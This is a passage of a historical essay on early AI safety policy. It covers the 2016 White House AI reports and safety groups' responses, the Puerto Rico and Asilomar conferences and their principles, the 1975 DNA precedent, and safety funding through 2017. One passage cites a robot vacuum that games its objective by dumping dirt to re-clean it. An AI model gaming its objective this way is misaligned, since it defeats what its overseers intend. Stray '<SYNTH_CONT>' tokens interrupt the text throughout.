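The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called broad regulation a mistake because AI was still young and existing laws covered it well. It said that fears of rogue AI depended on the idea that machines could become conscious. In his own response, Soares wrote that his concern was that machines might pursue their programmed goals "all too well", not that they might become conscious. The Chamber and MIRI disagreed about whether AI was dangerous and why, but both advised the government against broad regulation.

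The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, urged officials to avoid talk of doomsday and to intervene only when harm became a realistic enough prospect. Its analyst Ryan Hagemann quoted FLI to support this case for regulatory restraint. FLI had said that civilization would flourish if wisdom kept ahead of the power of technology, and that the best way to keep it ahead was to support safety research, not to impede the technology.

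One of the more alarmed responses came from Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". A few private citizens asked for laws, including one who wanted Congress to put AI technology in the public domain. But the National Science and Technology Council reported a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. MIRI's response alone would hardly have changed the outcome, but an official who wondered whether the long-term danger called for new laws would have found an organization founded to prevent that danger advising against them.

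### The same policies either way

The council published its report on October 12 with a companion plan for federal AI research. Wright and Hager (2016), in *White House OSTP Report*, counted 23 recommendations. Most concern topics such as open data, fairness, training and federal agencies' use of AI. Officials preferred to regulate products by adapting the rules that already governed them, but they were willing to write new ones. For example, a rule that took effect that August allowed commercial drones under 55 pounds to fly only by day, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator.

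The argument about long-term risk takes up about a page. The National Science and Technology Council defines General AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It describes Bostrom's intelligence explosion fairly, including the possibility of human extinction. But it argues that General AI is at least decades away, and that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near-to-medium term whether or not the fears are justified. It concludes that the fears "should have little impact on current policy".

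The conclusion follows from the middle step alone, whether General AI is five years away or fifty, because you can act without knowing the answer to a question if it would not change what you do. The claim about timing matters because it makes the middle step plausible. While General AI is a long way off, it is easy to believe that the government can do nothing about it beyond what it has other reasons to do.

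The middle step is right for some policies. The report recommends better testing of AI systems, agencies with technical staff, and a mature field of AI safety engineering, and a government should want all three whether or not it fears superintelligence. The research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is useful for cleaning robots and may also be useful for much more capable machines.

The step fails for policies that only the long-term danger could justify. Altman's reporting requirement is an example. Making companies demonstrate their systems to a new agency might be the only way for the government to learn of superhuman AI in time, but it wastes everybody's time if such AI is not a real possibility. Research funding is another example. The council itself recommends investing in research on managing the challenges of longer-term AI, and how much to invest depends on how seriously one takes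 those challenges. FLI's 5% would be hard to defend to someone who dismissed them entirely.

Officials also recommended a steady increase in federal and private spending on AI research. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, said at the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. This position is sensible if Bostrom's fears are unfounded, but if they are justified, faster progress may leave less time to learn how to control the results. Someone who shared those fears could still support public research, because it is open and trains people who might later work on safety, but would have to weigh that benefit against the lost time. The council's argument does not allow for this tradeoff.

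The council also wrote as if the fears were either justified or not, when officials could know only that they had some probability of being justified. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Whether an early precaution is worth taking depends on that probability, the size of the loss and how long the precaution takes to put in place. A new regulatory agency might take years to set up and staff, so a government that waited until the danger was near could act too late.

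In the council's defense, it had asked people who thought the fears were justified what to do, and they had told it to fund research and avoid broad regulation. The Niskanen Center, which thought the fears were speculative, had also advised against regulating, so "almost exactly the same policies" was a fair description of much of the advice. This agreement is good evidence for the middle step if the safety organizations had examined particular rules and found them harmful, but very weak evidence if they simply had no proposal ready.

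The council ends the passage with a weaker conclusion, that these concerns should not be the main driver of public policy for AI. Almost anyone could have agreed, including Altman, because a concern can justify an agency or a reporting rule even when it is far from the main driver of policy.

### How sure officials were about the timing

In a letter at the front of the report, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's general intelligence within 20 years. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the consensus among private-sector experts was that this was "at least decades" away. But its footnote to that sentence said expert estimates ranged from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries away.

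Later in the report, officials cited the 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought human-level General AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds by 2040 cannot easily call it very unlikely by 2036, unless they think nearly all of that chance falls in the last four years. Officials called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, which was reasonable. They also cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and another that found most forecasts of General AI had placed it within the next 20 years, no matter when they were made. This record gives equal reason to distrust claims that General AI is close and confident claims that it is at least decades away.

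In December Holdren and Smith signed another letter with nearly the same sentence, but with "unlikely" in place of "very unlikely". They did not explain the change, and it may have been only stylistic.

### Watching for milestones

To deal with the uncertainty, officials recommended that Felten's subcommittee monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones, and that it also consider reporting to the public. They wanted the government to follow progress in other countries. They also recommended that industry keep the government informed about its progress, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". The recommendation to industry was close to the first item in Altman's proposal, except that companies could decline to share this information.

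The National Science and Technology Council had asked researchers what signs would show that General AI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer. One was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all the routine housecleaning a person does. Another was a single method doing work that had previously needed several. The third was progress on specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one task to others. In the council's example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish would quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

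The 2016 report's milestones were well chosen. By 2023 GPT-4 could translate between many languages and write Russian verse, and it used one general method for work that had once needed separate programs. An official rereading the report then could have seen that AI had largely reached two of the three kinds of milestone. But none of the report's recommendations tied an action to a milestone, so the official would not have learned from it what to do next.

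### MIRI, Hibbard and the president

MIRI called the result "very promising" and was glad that the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. It also noted that officials had cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and its own paper on AI forecasting. In its post on the report, MIRI quoted in full, without objection, the argument that the fears should have little impact on current policy. It judged the policy recommendations on general AI "reasonable" and hoped they would lead to a deeper conversation among researchers. An organization that had wanted regulation and failed to get it would not have written this. MIRI had asked for research and no broad regulation, and on paper it got both.

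Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, mocked the report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) for comparing the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He admitted that the report only attributed this comparison to others. He compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public.

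Hibbard complained that officials who underestimated AI had made weak recommendations about openness. He thought the public had a right to know the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems. He accepted that publishing the methods might help people with bad intentions, so he also wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He gave no date for superhuman AI, so his demand for government action, like Altman's, did not depend on the danger being close.

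Obama gave his own view to *Wired* that autumn. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term security. He also saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He said that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, or whatever the latest estimates were, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to figure it out.

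Obama's reasoning depends on long timelines more openly than anything in the report. It also depends on enough warning, because his grandchildren can figure it out only if signs of general AI appear well before it arrives and the remaining years are enough to solve the problem. If an intelligence explosion is possible, as Bostrom argued, nobody can count on having that warning or enough time. Obama and Bostrom could have agreed on when general AI would arrive and still disagreed about whether to act in 2016.

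### Jobs, the Senate and the new administration

The White House was much more willing to recommend action on employment. The Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on December 20, 2016. Researchers' estimates of the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two ranged from 9% to 47%. In an accompanying summary of the same title, White House staff said that nobody could make specific predictions, so policymakers should prepare for a range of outcomes. They recommended investing in AI, educating people for new kinds of work, and helping workers who lost their jobs, including by strengthening unemployment insurance.

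Here too officials argued that most of the policies would be worthwhile whatever AI did. Unlike in the October argument about General AI, they added that the policies would become more important the more AI changed the economy, and that the government would have to consider stronger measures, such as creating jobs, if AI displaced a significant proportion of workers. They treated wide uncertainty about jobs as a reason to prepare, but recommended changing very little for General AI, with estimates of its arrival ranging from 2030 to centuries away. The simplest explanation is that unemployment was a familiar problem that voters cared about and that agencies and programs already addressed.

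Congress took an interest only after the election, when Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee on November 30. The witnesses were Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Moore and Horvitz had already spoken at the White House workshops. Nobody from MIRI, FHI or FLI testified. Brockman asked the government to support open basic research, help measure AI progress publicly, and coordinate with industry on safety, security and ethics. These requests resembled the October recommendations, and he did not ask for the regulator that his co-founder Altman had called for.

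By then the officials who had run the process had less than two months left in office. Donald Trump became president on January 20, 2017. *The New York Times* reported that March that the staff of the chief technology officer, for whom Felten and Lyons had worked, had fallen from 24 people before the election to one. OSTP had no permanent director until January 2019. In March 2017, three months after the Obama White House had recommended wage insurance, the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told Axios that AI was so far from taking American jobs, perhaps 50 to 100 years, that it was not on his radar screen.

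The October report contained advice and no rules, so the new administration had nothing to repeal. The research plan lasted longer. *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018), from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, collects the comments the government received when it asked in September 2018 how to update the plan. According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the June 2019 version kept most of the 2016 plan and added one strategy, on partnerships between government and industry.

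## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences and what they committed anyone to

In January 2015 and January 2017, FLI held conferences for AI researchers and people who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. The first led to an open letter and the second to a list of 23 principles. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed both. If the safety organizations had wanted to ask for rules with leading researchers' support, these conferences were their best opportunities.

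### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The first conference ran from January 2 to 5, 2015, in San Juan. Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and CSER supported it, and its stated goal was to identify promising research directions. According to the program in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), sessions covered how and when people would create human-level AI and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". A session on law and ethics on the last morning, with Google's general counsel on the panel, covered how to improve legislation and who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. The program dealt with law mostly as it applied to cars, weapons and financial systems, and none of the listed speakers or panelists worked for a government.

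FLI kept reporters out, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. This probably made the discussion franker, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether anyone in San Juan suggested going to governments.

FLI announced the open letter on January 11 in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter's page, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now gives the number of signatures as "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on a counter.

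The same page is wrongly dated October 28, 2015, more than nine months after the letter came out. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included a claim, later dropped, that gave the same date for the publication of the regulation letter he and Altman had drafted. His lawyers may well have found FLI's page and mistaken one letter for the other. If so, there is even less reason to think the regulation letter was ever published.

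FLI's letter recommends "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, which it explains as making them do what people want. It does not call for any law, regulator or limit on anyone's work, and the word "law" appears once, in a list of academic fields. The letter refers to "potential pitfalls" but does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

People with different views could easily sign such a letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI signed it, and so did Oren Etzioni, who argued the next year that general AI could wait. Open Philanthropy, which had sent staff to the conference, was unsure whether the signers meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. It reasoned that if they did, the problem deserved more serious attention, and if they did not, the experts best placed to examine the problem had not engaged with it, which was also a reason to prepare. The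 second half of this argument is weaker, because inattention among experts may show that a problem is neglected but is not evidence that the problem is real.

### The research priorities and Musk's gift

The letter came with a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Much of it is about computer science. One problem, which they call validity, is that a system may meet its formal requirements and still behave badly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner should be required to keep the floor clean. If it is told instead to clean up as much dirt as possible, it will dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

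In the document, Russell and colleagues treat policy as a set of questions. They ask which policies are worth studying and how to judge them, and suggest criteria such as whether anyone could verify compliance and whether a policy would stifle desirable technology. They mention the law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission but do not endorse it.

They argue that a "non-negligible" probability of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future is enough to justify long-term research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. This argument does not require short timelines. They also point out that experts have been badly wrong before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

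The same reasoning could justify a rule that imposes little burden, such as Altman's reporting requirement, but Russell and colleagues apply it only to research. One difference is that a wasted research grant does little harm beyond the lost money, while a bad rule affects people who never agreed to it. Russell and colleagues may also have been thinking of their audience. They complain that some people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a label they "vigorously contest", and a call for regulation would have made it harder to rebut.

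On January 15 Musk gave FLI $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and "I agree with them". Three months earlier, at MIT, he had leaned toward regulatory oversight, but his donation funded research, as the researchers' letter had asked.

The call for proposals left room for policy. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) expected roughly half the money to go to computer science and a fifth to policy. It invited applications for policy centers that would compare options ranging from industry guidelines to "mandatory regulations", largely by forecasting how AI would develop under each. FLI had thus not rejected binding rules in early 2015, but wanted someone to work out which ones would be good. That was a reasonable first step, provided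 that someone later acted on the findings.

### How FLI made the Asilomar principles

The second conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast. FLI's aim was to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision for AI. The account in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes a process that began well before anyone arrived:

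1. FLI staff read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles.
2. They surveyed the attendees before the conference, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list significantly.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts. They improved some principles, added several new ones and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
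4. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle, and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported.

Twenty-three principles met the 90% approval threshold. That threshold is high enough to make the list good evidence of what the people at Asilomar could agree on. But it also let slightly more than a tenth of them block any sentence. When there were competing versions, it favored the one the fewest people objected to, which is often the vaguer one. FLI's account does not list the versions that failed, so it is impossible to say whether anyone proposed firmer wording.

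The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives two totals for its signers. The text counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all, while the counter at the top of the page shows 5,720, probably because the text is older. Any visitor to the page can add a name, so the researchers' signatures are more informative than the total.

### Which principles could become rules

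Some of the principles are already close to being laws. Under one, an AI system that takes part in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. A legislature could enact that almost as written, because it specifies the setting, the duty and who checks. Under another, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, and a regulator could turn that into a requirement to keep records. Both deal with systems that people were already using or could easily imagine using.

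The principles closest to the concerns of the safety organizations are much harder to turn into rules. The third principle calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers. No government could enforce this, and it does not specify what researchers should tell policymakers.

The fifth Asilomar principle is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". In 2017, there were no safety standards for advanced AI that a regulator could enforce. A voluntary promise is least reliable in a race, since a company that keeps it may lose to one that does not. Soares had wanted policymakers to supply incentives for cooperation, but the principle leaves cooperation to the developers.

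The nineteenth principle, Capability Caution, says that since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It is a rule about what to believe, and even the signers disagreed about what it implied. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked it, because he thought it hinted that superhuman AI was coming very soon and distracted from problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy, who runs a computer security laboratory at the University of Louisville, took it to mean that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that, as cryptographers prepare for the worst case. The principle supports neither reading, because it concerns how capable AI might become rather than when, and declining to assume a limit is different from assuming there is none.

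Under the twentieth and twenty-first Asilomar principles, people should manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" and plan for its risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million can both sign, although by this standard the first should want 100,000 times as much planning as the second.

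The twenty-second Asilomar principle comes closest to a demand for regulation. It says that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It does not say what the measures are, who would impose them or how anyone would recognize such a system. Altman had supplied some of these details in March 2015 in his list of precautions for developers, which a drafter could have combined with the principle to begin writing a bill.

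None of the 23 principles gives a date. The preamble mentions only "the decades and centuries ahead", so a researcher who expected superintelligence by 2030 and one who expected it in 2200 could both sign. Leaving out timelines probably made the agreement possible. But an official who read the principles would learn only that many researchers thought advanced AI was important, not whether it was urgent.

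### Who adopted them

FLI reported that research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. A research director's signature does not bind the company, and the principles did not provide for anyone to check whether signers followed them.

The most official endorsement came from California. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley, who wrote and introduced the resolution, told Techwire that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all 23 and states that the legislature "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for AI and related public policy. Its only instruction is to send copies to Kiley. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles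 "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

In 2023 another assemblyman introduced a nearly identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), judged the principles as relevant as ever, though it said that six years was several lifetimes in technology. The principles require nothing specific, which makes it easier for them to stay relevant. No organization had registered support or opposition, not even FLI, which had called that March for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The Assembly passed the resolution 74–0, and the last action recorded in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) is its referral to a Senate committee in August.

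The committee's analysis also lists other AI bills from that session, including one to create a state Office of Artificial Intelligence and one to set legal requirements for automated decision tools. Both had stalled in appropriations committees, which review what bills would cost. The resolution did not cause them to stall, but the contrast suggests why it passed so easily.

### The other Asilomar

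Another group of scientists had met at Asilomar in 1975, and federal rules followed almost at once. They worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. A colleague warned him that the result might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and he held off. In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend such experiments until they could assess the hazards. Many protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

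About 150 scientists then met in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present, to decide how to resume. The fullest account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote the rules. On the last morning, the participants approved a provisional statement by a show of hands, with four or five against. The next day, an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

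Detailed guidelines followed in July 1976, matching each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and exit showers, and to a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law on the subject, but NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. Institutions with NIH funding must still follow the guidelines, and private companies have done so voluntarily, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

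The biologists had advantages over the AI researchers. Their dangerous experiments were already possible, so they could say exactly what to stop, whereas no rapidly self-improving AI was known to exist in 2017. They also had a funder that could enforce an agreement. The US government paid for some AI research, but companies such as Google and Facebook paid for their own. FLI published its account of the principles on January 18, 2017, two days before the administration that had studied AI policy left office.

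The biologists also had more to fear from doing nothing than the AI researchers did. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that scientists feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". At the conference, a law professor described the lawsuits they might face, and Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' predictions made them more determined to reach agreement. In 2017, the White House had just advised against broad regulation of AI, so AI researchers had little reason to offer strict rules of their own to head off worse ones.

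The 1975 case also suggests that regulating too early need not be a disaster if someone has the authority to loosen the rules. Scientists wrote the guidelines before they understood the hazards, which turned out to be small. But the guidelines included a procedure for amending them, and NIH relaxed them as evidence came in, so research was delayed only briefly.

### Whether the principles took the place of regulation

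Critics of voluntary AI codes have accused companies of "ethics washing", or endorsing ethical principles to avoid legislation. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, raised a version of this complaint in a letter to the first Asilomar conference. The group wrote that their profession was not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and that the public had to take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

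The complaint applies more strongly to 2017, because the biologists' agreement at least became binding on federally funded laboratories. But the 2017 principles had no regulation to displace. The White House had already decided against broad rules before the conference met, and the safety organizations had not asked for any. A fairer criticism is that the principles let signers feel they had dealt with the danger when they had only agreed that it deserved attention.

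FLI answered that shared values had to come first. Jessica Cussins, its AI policy lead, said in 2018 that California's support helped establish "a framework of shared values" among policymakers and researchers. This argument has some merit. The 2015 letter mentioned only pitfalls, and in 2016 AAAI still reported wide skepticism about superintelligence among AI researchers. By 2017, prominent researchers were signing statements about existential risk and self-improving machines, which an official who wanted to regulate AI could have cited.

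The biologists, however, had made their request before they had consensus. In 1974 Berg's group asked for a pause in specific experiments while many colleagues objected, and broad agreement came seven months later at a conference called to settle the terms. Consensus therefore probably doesn't have to come first, though a pause is easier to request when the experiments are already under way.

FLI also did little at first to turn the agreement into rules. When California endorsed the 23 principles, FLI encouraged other governments to support them too, but proposed no law to put any of them into effect. By February 2026 Tegmark was arguing that safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers had to make the limits law.

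## Where money and staff went between 2014 and 2022

Signing a set of principles takes no money or staff, so budgets are better evidence of what the safety organizations thought was worth doing. The main evidence for 2014–2017 is a 2017 survey that Sebastian Farquhar compiled for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. The AI Impacts spending figure for 2014 is based on this survey.

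### Farquhar's survey

Farquhar looked for projects explicitly meant to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He relied on how projects described themselves and on what people in the field told him. When an organization also worked on other things, he estimated the share of its work that concerned AI safety. For companies, he used conversations to guess how much of their researchers' time went to safety, and valued each researcher at $300,000 a year.

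He tried to count money in the year someone spent it, not the year a donor promised it, so he assumed that the researchers who won FLI grants in 2015 spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016 and 31% in 2017. The table gives CEA's figures, with the smallest categories combined and strategy's share calculated from the totals.

| Millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
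| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| Strategy's share of the total | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |

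Strategy's share of spending halved between 2014 and 2016, just as elite attention was rising. Spending on strategy nearly doubled over those two years, but technical spending grew almost fivefold. The share fell because new donors and companies arrived and paid mostly for technical research, not because people gave up strategy for computer science. The starting figure of 46% is also less informative than it seems, because it mostly reflects the relative sizes of FHI and MIRI.

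The company figures are the least reliable in the table. Farquhar warned that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work. Several researchers had made such a move, which would shrink strategy's share even if nobody changed what they worked on. Without the companies, the share still falls, but by less, from 46% in 2014 to 36% in 2015 and 30% in 2016.

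Farquhar called the 2017 forecast "a very loose guess". He also gave a total of $10.5 million, which includes $1 million he assumed for the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that trains people in reasoning. Strategy's share of that total is about 20%. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but the figures in his own table give 61%. Either way, they grew more slowly than the whole field, which doubled.

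The table has no line for policy advocacy. AI strategy is research, and the nearest thing to advocacy was outreach, on which the field spent less than $0.2 million in 2016. (The published table has outreach jumping to $1.10 million in 2017, but Farquhar seems to have switched the labels for outreach and ethics. The new money was for ethics research at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon.)

Farquhar left out people working on near-term AI policy and would have counted any advice FHI gave to officials as strategy, so his figures can't rule out that people from the safety organizations were talking to governments. But in a field this small, he would very likely have noticed an organization that spent even a few hundred thousand dollars a year lobbying for rules on advanced AI.

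His staff estimates are similar. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had about one each. FHI and a new center it ran with Cambridge made up the only large group working on strategy. A team at Yale that studied the global politics of AI worked for little or no pay.

Farquhar worried about this imbalance. He wrote that funding for non-technical work had not kept up with the field, and that policymakers might later lack guidance on long-run strategy. He thought the likely cause was that people knew less about how to train someone for this work than for technical research, and he suggested setting up a PhD or master's course.

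### What FLI paid for

FLI spent most of Musk's gift on a research competition. On July 1, 2015, it announced 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) put the awards at about $7 million, though the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million. Most of the projects were technical. For example, three teams worked on how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and a team at Carnegie Mellon worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions.

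The largest policy grant, $1.5 million, went to the center run by Oxford and Cambridge and was about a fifth of the money, as FLI had planned. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* includes a warning that "unregulated and unconstrained development could incur significant dangers". But the center's job was to study policy, not to campaign for it.

Some of the smaller grants funded projects that came closer to addressing what governments should do. One team proposed to model the ways people might build superintelligence and calculate how much precautions would help, including government requirements that developers build in safety measures. Another planned to work out what the AI safety community should fund and "what it should call on policymakers to do". A third planned a one-day meeting on AI and jobs, to be held in Washington so that policymakers would come.

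These projects were sensible for people who did not yet know what to ask for, but they were small. AI Impacts, which studied when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow, received $49,310. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), that money and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

FLI was willing to run a political campaign, but the one it planned for 2016 was against nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 for general support that year, when FLI planned to spend about $150,000 on a news operation, at least $150,000 on another AI conference and about $100,000 on the nuclear weapons campaign. The campaign aimed to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that made new nuclear weapons, and the budget included $45,000 for part-time student organizers. FLI's main plans for the year did not include a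 campaign for laws on advanced AI, though the White House asked for advice on the subject that year.

In May 2017, Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to run a second competition for technical research, according to a grant record on Longterm Wiki.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy entered the field through FLI's competition. Its staff read the applications with help from Dario Amodei and concluded that the $6 million Musk's gift provided for the round would not cover all the good proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which is included in the total FLI announced.

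Open Philanthropy's larger grants came later and went mostly to technical research organizations. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, and in 2017 it granted MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). It also made large grants to university groups led by Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

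Open Philanthropy gave FHI just under $2 million in March 2017. FHI planned to put more than half into reserves, so that it could offer people jobs without waiting for other grants, and to hire junior researchers with the rest. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists FHI's "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy" among the concerns about the grant, even though FHI had access to government.

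The largest grant by far was $30 million to OpenAI over three years, also in March 2017. At $10 million a year, it was more than Farquhar had forecast for the entire field a month earlier. Most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. Under the partnership, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance.

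Two grants that year paid for academic work on government and politics. UCLA's law school received $1,536,222 to hire two fellows for three years to publish papers and hold workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led the Yale team, received $299,320 for two research assistants and other costs, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. The two grants totaled about $1.8 million, or one sixteenth of the OpenAI grant.

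That comparison depends on what counts as governance. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020 after moving there from MIRI, counts companies' norms and institutions as AI governance, along with government laws. He guessed that between 35% and 90% of the OpenAI grant had supported governance. Even 35% would be $10.5 million, nearly six times what UCLA and Yale received.

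By Muehlhauser's definition, Open Philanthropy spent heavily on governance in 2017, but it spent most of that money on influence inside a laboratory. Musk and Altman had made a similar choice in 2015, when they put off their letter to the government and founded OpenAI. Karnofsky's board seat gave him a say in what OpenAI did but not in what DeepMind did, whereas a law could have covered both.

Open Philanthropy also found it harder to spend money on strategy than on technical work. Dewey (2017), the program officer in charge of the subject, said of strategy in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that "we're not really sure how to build this field". He could fund professors who already had the right technical skills, and their students, but he knew of no academic discipline that combined geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology. He described his strategy work as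 scattered and experimental, though it included frequent contact with government groups and think tanks.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The best evidence that a safety organization turned to policy in 2015 is FLI's open letter that summer, which called for a global ban on developing offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands of people signed it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). FLI was joining an existing cause, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been active since at least April 2013. FLI also gave $136,000 through its grant competition to a project led by Heather Roff on how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". A year later, Richard Mallah repeated the call for an international agreement in FLI's response to the White House.

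FLI made this request publicly, with the support of prominent scientists, so at least one safety organization knew how to campaign for a binding rule. Farquhar's figures may also understate this kind of near-term policy work.

But the campaign's supporters feared what armies would do with machines that followed orders, not the uncontrollable machines that worried Bostrom. Even if every government had agreed to the ban, companies could have kept developing general AI as before. The letter is an exception to the rule that safety organizations did not ask for laws in this period, but it did not address the risk they existed to reduce.

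Not everyone in the field thought a ban was wise, either. An early career guide listed as an open question whether limiting such weapons would push their development underground or toward less responsible countries and groups.

### Governance groups from 2017 to 2022

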